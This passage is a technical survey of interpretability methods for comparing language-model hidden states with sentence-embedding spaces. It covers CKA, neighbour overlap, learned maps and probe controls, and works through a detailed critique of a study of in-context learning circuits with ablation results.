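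Training could make one model's distances a curved function of another's. Shi and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which two models learn from the same kind of data, one with InfoNCE, the type of contrastive loss that BGE M3 uses, and the other with a variant called the spectral contrastive loss. Given enough data, the two models order all distances identically, but one set of distances is a curved function of the other, and CKA stays below 1. In simulations of this case, 94 of 96 pairs of models agreed on the complete order of distances among eight test items, though only after about 17 billion training examples.

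The effect seems to be small in trained networks. Shi and colleagues measured, in 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models, how much of the mismatch in squared distances an increasing curve could explain beyond a straight line. The median was about 0.04% at middle depth and 0.12% at the last layer. They also trained image networks with the two contrastive losses and found, contrary to their prediction, that these networks disagreed even about nearest neighbours. These measurements do not cover a decoder paired with a sentence encoder, but the same check is easy to run there. One can fit an increasing curve from the distances in one space to those in the other and measure how much of the disagreement it removes. If most of the disagreement remains, a low CKA reflects real differences in which texts the two models place close together or far apart.

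## Mapping hidden states into a sentence-embedding space

A researcher can train a map that predicts a text's sentence embedding from its hidden state, then score the predictions on new texts. If the sentence encoder comes with a decoder, the researcher can also turn each predicted embedding back into words. CKA and neighbour overlap instead compare how the two spaces arrange the same texts, without mapping vectors from one space to the other.

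### Fitting and scoring a map

The hidden states first need a common scale. One centres each coordinate on the training texts and divides it by its standard deviation, so that a few coordinates with very large values do not dominate the fit. Let $x_i$ be the normalised hidden state of text $i$ and $y_i$ its sentence embedding. A linear map consists of a weight matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

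$$\sum_i \lVert x_iW + b - y_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and with it the method is called ridge regression. (*From Associations to Activations* applies ridge regression to the similarities between words instead of to the vectors.)

The usual score on held-out texts is the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings. Retrieval is a harder test that measures how often the predicted vector is closer to its own text's embedding than to any other text's. The two scores can differ widely when all the embeddings share a large common component. In that case, a map that always predicts the average embedding gets a high cosine similarity, but its retrieval is no better than chance.

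### From rotation to neural network

The strictest map in common use is a pure rotation or reflection, known as orthogonal Procrustes. For centred matrices $X$ and $Y$ of equal width it has a closed solution:

$$\min_{QQ^\top = I}\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = UV^\top, \quad\text{where } X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$$

is the singular value decomposition. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can succeed only if the two spaces already arrange the texts alike. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths among the method's requirements, but Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, get around this by rotating only the directions that the decomposition matches and dropping the rest. The number of texts matters too. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits rotations on 750 claims in spaces of at least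 3,072 dimensions, where the data fix the rotation only on the directions that the claims span.

Linear regression can also stretch some directions and discard others, and a neural network can bend the space. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared all three on small language models that had each learned a single language. They fitted the maps on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences and tested them on about 1,000 more. These are averages over 36 language pairs at the final layer:

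| Map | Correct translation retrieved | Mean squared error | CKA after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes | 88.7% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear regression | 81.4% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Rotation raises retrieval from almost nothing to 89% but does not change CKA. CKA indicates that two spaces can be aligned but does not identify the map between them. The more flexible maps get closer to the target on average but retrieve worse, probably because they distort angles to reduce the squared error, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. The rotation also worked on a different task. When Zhou and colleagues inserted the rotated English state for one country into a German model's prompt about another, the first country's capital became more likely in 85% of cases. The same happened in 98% of cases with the German model's own state and in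 about 50% with random vectors.

Murphy and Brostow likewise found that rotation accounts for most of the mapping's accuracy. They mapped the directions at a given layer that most raise a model's tendency to produce a particular word, rather than the hidden states themselves. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words, used it to carry other words' directions into a second language model, and compared the side effects on the remaining vocabulary with those of the second model's own directions. In late layers the correlation was 0.72 for rotation and 0.78 for ridge regression. Adding a rescaling based on each model's own covariance raised the correlation for rotation to 0.77, so regression's advantage came mostly from stretching the space.

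Studies agree less about which layers map well. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, mapped hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B into Llama 3 8B and decoded them with Llama's output head. This gave correct answers to 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions with final-layer states and to none with states from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up. They conclude that linear compatibility arises only in the last layers. This is a poor test of middle layers, though, because the output head is built for final-layer states, and Llama's own middle-layer states would not suit it either. Zhou and colleagues, who scored by retrieval, got their best results in the middle layers.

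All these maps are between language models. A sentence encoder has a different training objective, so a rotation may well fall further short when mapping hidden states into its embedding space.

### SONAR, an encoder with a decoder

In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) trained an encoder and a decoder together on translation between 200 languages. The encoder averages its token vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers, which is the decoder's only input from the sentence. Two other loss terms, with small weights, bring the vectors of translations closer together and train the decoder to restore corrupted sentences.

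The relative weights of reconstruction and translation in training involve a trade-off. When Duquenne and colleagues weighted them equally in one variant, the decoder reproduced sentences almost word for word, scoring 94.6 out of 100 on an overlap measure, but 15.9% of sentences were no longer closest to their own translation. The released version scores 41.7 on overlap, and its error rate for matching translations is 1.4%. It tends to keep the sense and change the wording. In one example, "cautioned" comes back as "warned". Duquenne and colleagues also warn that the decoder may restore information from language patterns it learned in training instead of from the vector, a caution that applies to everything built on SONAR.

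### ParaScopes: decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, used SONAR to study what a language model's internal vectors contain about text it has not yet written. They used Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,072 numbers, and the model's own answers to a varied set of writing prompts. They trained a linear map to predict the SONAR embedding of a paragraph from vectors at the double line break before it. These vectors were what each attention and feed-forward step in the last 12 layers added to the hidden states (the $a_n^l$ and $f_n^l$ of the earlier formula), rather than the hidden states $x_n^l$ themselves. SONAR's decoder then turned the predicted embedding into text.

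A second method needs no training. Pochinkov and colleagues gave the same model a prompt containing only a line break, replaced the internal vectors at that break with the saved vectors, and let it generate up to 128 tokens.

They compared both outputs with the original paragraph, using cosine similarity in a separate embedding model and a language model as judge. Text generated from an empty prompt set the low end of the scale. In other baselines, the model was given the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the paragraph but no earlier context. Two references set the high end: a new paragraph generated from the full context, and the original paragraph after it had been encoded and decoded by SONAR.

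| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Basic shared details | Details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | | |
| Transplanted state | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| 5 tokens revealed | 0.50 | | 55% | 17% |
| 10 tokens revealed | | 51% | | |
| Learned map | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99% | | 79% |
| SONAR encode and decode | 0.94 | | | |

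From these scores Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the vectors hold information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text. This equivalence is based on comparing the resulting paragraphs, and for the learned map it reflects mainly their subject matter. It does not mean that one can read the next five tokens from the vectors. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes for individual tokens eight positions ahead in general text did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

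The baselines are also weakest on subject. The vectors at the line break can carry information from the prompt and every earlier paragraph, while the revealed-token baselines get none of that text. A map that recovered only the topic of the whole document would therefore beat them on subject and fail on details, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Comparing each prediction with other paragraphs of the same document would help to show whether the map recovers anything specific to the paragraph being predicted.

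Transplanting the state gives better evidence that it carries information specific to the next paragraph, because this method uses no fitted map and does nearly as well on details as revealing five tokens. In a further test on Gemma 2 9B with 20 pairs of topics, text generated from a state just before the paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 for text generated from the state at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues call this planning, by which they mean that information about the text can be decoded before the text appears. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the internal feature to influence the future token.

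Predicting an outline of the whole answer from the vectors at the end of the prompt worked less well. The judge found at least a moderate subject match in 54% of cases, but at least minimal shared detail in only 24%. One outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, came out as one about small dinosaurs.

### What the map can add by itself

A linear map from 3,072 to 1,024 dimensions has about 3.1 million weights. The ParaScopes map takes 24 vectors of 3,072 dimensions at once, so it has about 75 million. Each output coordinate depends on 73,728 weights, which Pochinkov and colleagues fitted on 100,000 paragraphs. If the map were fitted on only 70,000 paragraphs, it could generally match any targets exactly, including random ones. Scoring on held-out texts exposes such memorisation but leaves a subtler problem.

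With centred data, the prediction of ridge regression for a new hidden state $x$ is

$$\hat y = x\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y = \sum_i c_i(x)\,y_i$$

where the $c_i(x)$ are numbers that depend on $x$. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of training embeddings, whatever the hidden state contains. If the training texts fall into a few topics, the map can do well by picking the right topic, and the decoder will write a fluent paragraph about it.

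This happened in brain research. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two methods that map brain scans to image and text features, then use a generative model to turn those features into a picture. The results were convincing on a dataset whose test images resembled the training images. On another dataset, designed without such overlap, the methods produced realistic pictures even when the person had seen a plain geometric shape. With scrambled brain data, Shirakawa and colleagues still got plausible pictures by generating five and keeping the best.

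ParaScopes has comparable examples. The original of one paragraph describes a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, and the decoded version a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. The topic is right and the rest is invention, but nothing in the decoded text marks which is which. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the evidence in a convincing output $C$ for a real success $T$ as a ratio,

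$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

A good decoder is likely to produce convincing text whether or not the information is present, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Researchers therefore have to measure the denominator, which is how often the text is convincing when the information is absent.

### Controls for a trained map

A random split can put paragraphs from the same document in both the training and test sets. Leaving whole topics out of training tests whether the map does more than sort texts into familiar groups. Gorbett and Jana ran a similar test on maps between embedding models, which they fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews and then used for other tasks. A fixed classifier sorted news articles with 71% to 86% accuracy from the mapped vectors, compared with 92% to 93% from the target model's own embeddings. When it sorted questions by type, its accuracy was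 58% to 66% from the mapped vectors, compared with 95% to 97% from the target model's own embeddings.

**Shuffled targets.** This control retrains the map on randomly paired hidden states and embeddings, then scores it on correctly paired held-out texts. The result is a baseline for how well the procedure scores when the training pairs have no real relation. In Murphy and Brostow's experiment it was zero or slightly below. Shuffling only within topics is stricter, because a map that recovers only the topic will score as well as it did when trained on the correct pairs. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of brain decoding, describes a related check, in which the wrong answers in a retrieval test come from the same category as the right one. It also compares the diversity of the predictions with that of the targets, since a map that has collapsed onto a few topics gives predictions that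 are too similar.

The decoding step needs its own shuffled control. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a language model judged answers from lists of tokens decoded from hidden states. Its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.6% when it received another example's list, so the judge was not supplying the answers itself.

Shuffled targets have no pattern that carries over to new texts, so even a very powerful map fails on them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a control task that a powerful probe could pass. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by identifying words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

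A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

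For sentence embeddings, one could assign a random target vector to each possible main noun and train the map to predict it. A high held-out score would show that the map can succeed by identifying one word. Such results need careful interpretation because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the representation came from a randomly initialised model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language tasks because their ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents them as a baseline for probes.

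### Recoverable content and organised space

A learned map can fit a reference perfectly even when a kernel score for the same vectors is low. If the reference for the earlier four film and restaurant sentences is (topic, 2 × sentiment) and the hidden state is (topic, 0.1 × sentiment), linear regression multiplies the second coordinate by 20 and reproduces the reference exactly. CKA is only 0.25, and neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 0, because each sentence's nearest neighbour shares its topic in the hidden states but its sentiment in the reference. Procrustes gives an intermediate result, since the best rotation leaves the vectors unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to their targets.

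A learned map is a better test than a kernel score of whether a hidden state holds the content of a text. Hidden states also carry information about grammar, position and the next token, which a map can discard but which lowers a kernel score. The map is a worse test of whether meaning organises the space, because it can amplify a direction that hardly affects the distances between texts. A successful map also does not show that two networks work alike, as *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out for maps between networks.

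The choice between a map and a kernel score also affects attempts to locate a stage of processing. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so content that enters at one layer may remain recoverable through many later ones. A map's score can therefore stay level across layers where a kernel score rises and falls.

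## A worked case: tracing the meaning of an input through in-context learning

A kernel score can rise and fall from layer to layer, so researchers can use it to estimate where in a model a processing step happens. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, which Hakaze Cho, Mariko Kato, Yoshihiro Sakai and Naoya Inoue presented at ICLR 2025, does this for in-context learning. Cho and colleagues used neighbour overlap to argue that a language model collects the meaning of each text in its prompt at the colon after the text, then copies that meaning to the label. They also trained classifiers on the same hidden states and cut connections inside the model, so readers can check the scores against other evidence.

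### In-context learning and forerunner tokens

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call the examples *demonstrations* and the text to be classified the *query*. A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain the line "sentence: a warm and funny film sentiment: positive", a few more lines in the same format, and finally a review followed by "sentiment:" with no label. The model's answer is its prediction for the next token. Each demonstration has a text, a label and, just before the label, a token that Cho and colleagues call the *forerunner token*. The query has a text and a forerunner token but no label. In their prompts, the forerunner token is a colon and every label is a single token.

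The colon's hidden state is a natural place to look for the meaning of a text, because by then the model has processed the whole text but not yet its label. At the end of the prompt, the model also produces its answer from the colon's hidden state.

Other markers can work nearly as well as colons. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, accuracy was 91.6% with colons and 91.4% with @ in their place. It fell to 78.9% with the word "hello" and to 71.5% with "positive", which is one of the labels. Removing the colons, the line breaks and the words "sentence" and "sentiment" together reduced accuracy to 51.0%, about chance.

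### The three proposed steps

The proposal extends a mechanism called the induction circuit. Each layer's attention step has many *heads* that run in parallel, each with its own weights for choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. In an induction circuit, a head in one layer copies information about each token to the token after it. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, a head in a later layer uses that copied information to find the earlier B and copies it forward, so the model predicts B.

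Cho and colleagues propose that something similar happens with whole texts:

1. Encoding: the model gathers the meaning of each text, in the demonstrations and the query alike, in the hidden state of the colon after it.
2. Merging: in each demonstration, attention copies this encoding from the colon to the label token, whose hidden state then combines text and label.
3. Retrieval: attention at the query's colon picks out label tokens whose texts resemble the query and copies their content, which the output layer turns into an answer.

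Neighbour overlap is the main evidence for where encoding happens and part of the evidence for merging. The case for retrieval depends on attention patterns.

### How they measured the match

Cho and colleagues tested two families of open decoders, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). Most of their results are for Llama 3 70B, whose 80 layers make it easier to tell successive steps apart. They drew 512 texts from each of six classification datasets. Each text came after four demonstrations, which stayed fixed for that text.

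At each layer, the researchers took the hidden states of the text's last token, the colon and the label token. As the reference, they used BGE M3's `pooler_output` vector for the text without the demonstrations. The standard software computes this vector by passing the first token's final hidden state through one further layer, so it is not quite the sentence embedding that BGE M3's developers define.

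The score was neighbour overlap with cosine similarity and $k=64$, averaged over the datasets. The chance level is 64/512 = 0.125, or about 8 shared neighbours out of 64. This value was calculated rather than measured by randomly re-pairing the texts. Cho and colleagues also ran a control with texts from an unrelated dataset of tweets.

### Encoding at the colon

Of the three tokens, the colon matched BGE M3 best. Its score began at chance because every colon has the same vector at layer 0. It then rose until about layer 28 and stayed high through the remaining layers.

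The match is modest in absolute terms. *大規模言語モデルにおける In-context Learningの推論回路* (趙, 加藤 and colleagues, 2025), a shorter Japanese account by the same four researchers, plots these curves on an axis whose highest mark is 0.275. At that score, the colon's hidden state and BGE M3 would share about 18 of 64 neighbours, compared with 8 by chance.

Cho and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 12 and found that the score rose as they added more. Without demonstrations, texts with higher prediction loss matched BGE M3 slightly less well, with the score falling by about 0.01 for each additional unit of loss. This correlation disappeared with eight demonstrations. Cho and colleagues conclude that the ability to encode texts comes from the model's weights and that demonstrations improve it.

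Later work complicates that conclusion. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the hidden state of the query's last token in Llama 2 70B. The classifiers separated the classes almost as well without demonstrations as with eight, and increasing the number from 4 to 24 made little difference. Demonstrations did change the direction of the separation, so that it lined up with the output vectors of the label words.

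Both results can be true, because a direction can separate the classes without contributing much to the distances between texts. Demonstrations could raise the overlap by making an existing distinction more prominent. Yang and colleagues also found that the hidden states varied along fewer directions with more demonstrations, which fits this explanation.

The text accounts for only part of what the colon's hidden state contains. At layer 24 on SST-2, 趙 and colleagues compared hidden states for reviews placed after different numbers of demonstrations:

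| Hidden states compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same review, after 0 and after 12 demonstrations | 0.35 |
| Same review, after 8 and after 12 demonstrations | 0.93 |
| Different reviews, both after no demonstrations | 0.69 |
| Different reviews, both after 12 demonstrations | 0.83 |

So two different reviews in the same position can be much more alike than one review in two positions. All the prompts used for a single overlap score have the same number of demonstrations, so position affects every text in largely the same way, and the neighbours can still reflect differences between texts. But those differences are small compared with what the vectors have in common. Punctuation tokens are also prone to a few extreme coordinates, which could distort the cosines further.

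### The centroid classifier

As a check on the scores, Cho and colleagues trained a simple probe called a centroid classifier. They took 256 further prompts and averaged the colon's hidden states separately for each class, which gave one centroid $\bar h_y$ per label $y$. A new hidden state $h$ receives the label of the nearest centroid:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_y \lVert h - \bar h_y\rVert$$

The classifier's accuracy rose over much the same layers as neighbour overlap. In a comparison on the 70-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 84.3% of the time at layer 34 and 83.2% at the last layer, while the model's own answers were right only 66.2% of the time. By layer 34, the colon's hidden state separates the classes about as well as it ever will, and the later layers seem to turn that distinction into the right output word.

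Cho and colleagues argue that neighbour overlap is reliable because the two curves rise together. This does show that the overlap follows something relevant to the task. But the classifier measures only how well the hidden states separate the classes, and with such a large $k$ the overlap may mostly measure that too.

### How much sorting by label can produce

The label token shows how large this effect can be. At layer 0, before any attention, its vector depends only on the label word, so in a dataset with two labels the 512 vectors occupy only two points.

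Suppose that 256 of the texts are positive and 256 negative. Each positive text then has 255 others at exactly its own point, and its 64 "nearest neighbours" are an arbitrary selection from them. Suppose also that BGE M3 places every positive text closer to all other positive texts than to any negative one. Its 64 neighbours then come from the same 255 texts. Two unrelated selections of 64 from 255 have on average $64 \times 64/255 \approx 16$ members in common, so the score is

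$$\frac{64}{255} \approx 0.25$$

This is twice the chance level, even though the label token's vector contains no information about the text except its label. If only a share $q$ of BGE M3's neighbours have the same label as the text, the score is $q \times 64/255$, which falls to the chance level of 0.125 when $q$ is one half.

More labels raise this baseline. With $c$ equally common labels, perfect sorting gives $64/(512/c - 1)$. Cho and colleagues estimate the excess over chance as $0.125(c-1)$, which gives nearly the same totals. Unequal classes hardly change the average, provided each has more than 64 texts.

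| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Score from sorting by label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews | 2 | 0.25 |
| MR | film reviews | 2 | 0.25 |
| Financial Phrasebank | financial sentences | 3 | 0.38 |
| AGNews | news items | 4 | 0.50 |
| SST-5 | film reviews | 5 | 0.63 |
| TREC | questions | 6 | 0.76 |

The label word's own vector stays in the residual stream, so it can keep the label token's score high in every later layer. A label-token score of 0.25 is therefore not evidence that the token holds the meaning of the text. The colon has no such advantage because it is the same token in every prompt, which makes its lead over the label token more convincing.

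The same arithmetic also limits what we can conclude from the colon's own score. Two representations that sorted the texts perfectly by label and agreed about nothing else would score about 0.46, averaged over the six datasets. BGE M3 surely doesn't sort the texts perfectly, so 0.46 is an upper limit on the score that label sorting alone would produce. But the colon's scores are apparently well below this, and partial agreement about the classes would be enough to produce them. To find out whether the colon's hidden state matches BGE M3 on anything finer than the label, one could look for neighbours only among texts with the same label.

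### Evidence that label tokens receive the text

For the merging step, Cho and colleagues compared a model's hidden states at the colon in one layer with the same model's hidden states at the label token one layer higher. If attention copies the encoding across, texts that are neighbours at the colon should also be neighbours at the label token.

This test uses the letters A, B, C and so on instead of the usual labels. A label such as "positive" overlaps in meaning with positive reviews, so the label token's hidden state could resemble the colon's even if no information passed from the colon to the label. Letters have no such overlap, but they remove the raised baseline similarity completely only if the letter is unrelated to the class. If every positive review gets A and every negative one gets B, the label vectors still form two clusters at layer 0, as they do with words.

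The overlap between the colon and the label token increased gradually, then jumped once the colon's match with BGE M3 had finished rising. This timing would be expected if the model first encodes the text and then copies the result. But two tokens in the same prompt can also become similar because both draw directly on the same text, and the overlap score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

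Attention patterns give some further support. Cho and colleagues counted the heads in which the label token attended to the colon at least five times as strongly as it would if attention were spread evenly over all earlier tokens. The count peaked in the layers where the overlap jumped. The count was almost the same when they put a wrong label after the text, so these heads do not depend on whether text and label agree.

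They also don't depend on the token being a label. Tokens elsewhere in the prompt attended about as strongly to the token just before them, so these models seem to copy from one token to the next everywhere.

The best evidence that the label token carries information about the text comes from classifiers. On SST-2 and MR, Cho and colleagues trained a centroid classifier on the colon's hidden states and applied it to the label token's. In the layers where copying seemed to take place, it identified the text's class with high accuracy, whether the label in the prompt was right or wrong. A classifier that only recognised the label word would have failed on the wrong labels, and one trained on the label tokens themselves did show this pattern to an extreme degree.

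Correct labels raised the accuracy of the transferred classifier somewhat, and wrong ones lowered it. Cho and colleagues suggest that text and label occupy partly overlapping directions in the hidden state, so a label that matches the text strengthens the signal and one that doesn't weakens it. This could help explain why a few wrong labels in a prompt often do little harm.

### Retrieval by the query

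To study retrieval, Cho and colleagues looked for heads in which the query's colon attends strongly to the demonstrations' label tokens. These heads were most common somewhat above the layers where copying peaked. Fewer than half of them attended strongly to labels that were correct for the query. On one SST-2 prompt, a head in layer 31 put 95% of its label attention on the correct labels, while another head in the same layer put none there. Averaged over all heads, attention hardly favoured the correct labels. Similarity between query and demonstrations therefore matters only in the directions that some heads use, and a score computed on the whole hidden state could miss it.

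Retrieval seems to depend on similarity only for some tasks. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2 2B on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They replaced the vectors that determine the query's attention to the examples with vectors from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed. This makes sense for capitals, because every example illustrates the same rule and is equally relevant.

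*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found heads that match the class of the query with the classes of the demonstrations in classification tasks. The experiments used arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

### Cutting the connections

High scores can appear in a model that cannot yet do the task. Cho and colleagues found that, as Pythia 6.9B trained, their measures of all three steps emerged within the first 10,000 training steps, with encoding growing fastest. The model could not classify SST-2 reviews from demonstrations until around training step 50,000.

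To test whether the steps matter for the answer, they set the attention between particular tokens in Llama 3 8B to zero, starting from the lowest layer and extending the cut upwards, and measured how much accuracy fell. With four demonstrations and no cuts, the model was right 68.55% of the time, compared with 50.65% without demonstrations and 32.50% for random guessing. The table shows changes in percentage points, and its last column gives the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen connections from all layers.

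| Connection cut | Lowest 25% of layers | Lowest 50% | Lowest 75% | All layers | Random cut, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −4.98 | −15.82 | −23.43 | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to its colon | −13.87 | −21.10 | −24.74 | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Colon to label token | −2.24 | −3.45 | −3.39 | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Label tokens to query's colon | −5.14 | −10.03 | −11.36 | −10.22 | −0.06 |

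Random cuts caused losses of less than 2 points in all but one case, where the loss was 3.29. All four connections therefore matter more than arbitrary ones, but the effect sizes differ from those the three-step account predicts.

Cutting the demonstration texts off from their colons lowers accuracy to about 38%, below the 50.65% that the model reaches with no demonstrations. Losing the encodings cannot by itself explain this, since a model without demonstrations has no encodings of them either. Cho and colleagues suggest, for a related experiment, that the cut leaves later layers with something like a bare sequence of colons and labels, which misleads the model. The 30.60-point drop therefore includes harm from the damaged prompt as well as from the loss of the encodings.

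The cuts also give evidence about which layers encode the text. In Llama 3 70B, the colon's match with BGE M3 stopped rising about a third of the way up. If encoding were finished at that depth in the 8B model too, cuts in the upper half should add little, yet they nearly double the loss for the demonstration texts. Perhaps the upper layers can make up for connections missing lower down, which they might not need to do in an intact model. In either case, the text can still be needed above the layer where the score levels off.

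Under the three-step account, cutting the label tokens off from the query's colon should make the demonstrations useless and return accuracy to 50.65%. Accuracy stayed at about 58%, so some information from the demonstrations arrives by other routes. One possible route is attention from earlier colons to later ones, but cutting this in all layers lowered accuracy by only 1.56 points.

Better evidence for retrieval comes from prompts in which no demonstration has the query's correct label, so copying a label always gives a wrong answer. Llama 3 8B was right 33.43% of the time on such prompts. Cutting the connection between the label tokens and the query's colon raised its accuracy by 22.95 points, and raised Falcon 7B's by 29.26 points. The models therefore copy labels from the demonstrations even when this lowers their accuracy.

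### What the small second effect means

The connection from colon to label token carries the copying step, yet cutting it in every layer lowers accuracy by only 3.42 points. A random cut lowers it by 0.18 points, so the connection does contribute. But demonstrations improve accuracy by 17.90 points, and if their texts could reach the label tokens only through the colon, most of this gain should disappear. Cutting the label tokens off from the query lowers accuracy about three times as much as cutting the colon off from the label tokens. In Falcon 7B, the cut between colon and label lowers accuracy even less, by 1.27 points.

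The most likely explanation is that label tokens also draw on the text directly. The experiment allows this, because the cut removes only attention to the colon. Gao and Gao found about twenty heads in the middle layers through which the label token attends to the words of its own sentence and receives that sentence's class. Bakalova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different intervention. They replaced a connection's content with content from a prompt that had random words but the same separators, rather than setting the connection to zero. This removed only the connection's information about the particular texts, so the model could still detect the regular format. A direct connection from text to label was largely sufficient, and the separators needed to carry little more than the presence of the format.

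Bakalova and colleagues caution that the finding may not carry over, because their separator was a tab, while Cho and colleagues used a word and a colon. Separators also mattered more when examples were ambiguous. In a past-tense task where seven of the ten examples used verbs that do not change, such as "put", removing the separators' connections lowered the model's accuracy from 95% to 85%.

Cho and colleagues argue that label tokens do not collect the text directly, because if they did, cutting the texts off from the colons would do less harm. But that cut pushes accuracy below the level without demonstrations, so part of the harm must have another cause, which makes the argument much weaker. A more direct test would cut both routes from the text to the label token at once. If the loss then rose from 3 points to 10 or more, the label token must normally be able to get the text by either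 route.

Yang and colleagues also switched off the 10% of heads that attend most strongly to the preceding token. Accuracy fell from 80.57% to 33.11%, compared with 79.13% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. This is consistent with copying through the colon, but these heads act at every position in the prompt, including within the query, where Yang and colleagues found that they help to separate the classes. The large loss therefore shows that copying between adjacent tokens matters somewhere in the prompt, but not that it matters at the step from colon to label.

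The label token may also need only part of a text's meaning. Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class. On prompts with six demonstrations, this lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 2.87. A new sentence of the same class and length as the old one changed it by only 0.08. The label token may well contain more about its sentence, but in these two-class tasks only the class noticeably affected the answer.

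The copying claim is therefore only partly supported. The transferred classifiers show that the label token's hidden state contains information about at least the text's class. Neighbour overlap shows that the label token's arrangement of the texts becomes more like the colon's. Neither result establishes that the information came through the colon. Cutting that connection causes only a small loss, which suggests that much of the information came by another route or that the model can easily do without this one.

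### Limits of the evidence

Cho and colleagues used BGE M3 as their only reference for encoding, so their curves show agreement with one encoder's measure of similarity. All six datasets are classification tasks with at most six labels. A hidden state that represents little beyond the class would do well on most of these tests, so the results may not extend to tasks such as translation or question answering, where the details of a text matter.

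To save memory, Cho and colleagues stored each weight of the two largest models, Llama 3 70B and Falcon 40B, in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values before rescaling. The rounding changes the hidden states slightly and could change some of the neighbours near the cut-off of 64, but it is unlikely to explain a rise over 28 layers.

A more serious difficulty is that the clearest sequence of steps and the main cutting experiments come from different models. The sequence appears in the compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama, while the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version at full precision. In the smaller model, the encoding, merging and retrieval steps overlap across layers.

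## How token, prompt and reference encoder change the answer

Cho and colleagues looked for where Llama 3 70B represents the meaning of a text. They took the hidden states at one token, the colon, in one prompt format and compared them with embeddings from one encoder, BGE M3. A different token, prompt or reference encoder can move the best match to another part of the network, even with the same model and texts.

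### One set of nouns, two peaks

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera et al., ICML 2026) tests several of these choices on the same 5,000 English nouns, using eight decoder models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Two of the five references come from each model's own behaviour. In forced choice, the model saw a noun with up to 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 trials, so that every other noun appeared once as a candidate. In free association, the model gave five words in response to each noun, 126 times. Two nouns count as similar if they drew similar responses. The other three references are FastText, BERT and the cross-model consensus, which averages the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models over all their layers.

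Schiekiera and colleagues extracted each noun's hidden state in four ways. One averaged it over 50 web sentences containing the noun. The other three each used a single fixed prompt, which was either a question about the word's meaning or the instructions for one of the two behavioural tasks. All four used the hidden state at the noun's own tokens. The researchers then computed RSA at each layer, using an ordinary correlation.

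The match with forced-choice behaviour peaked at about 30% of the network's depth with the fixed prompts and at about 72% with averaging over sentences. Neighbour overlap also peaked deeper with averaging, at around layer 23 instead of roughly layers 8–12. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over natural sentences mixes a word's senses and topics, which dilutes the information about the word itself. In a natural sentence, the noun's hidden state also has to help predict what comes next.

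The reference also matters, but how much depends on the extraction method. With the fixed prompts, the curves for different references had an average correlation of 0.85 across layers. With averaging, the average correlation was only 0.37, so the layer that best matches one reference may be a poor match for another. The table gives averages over models and layers.

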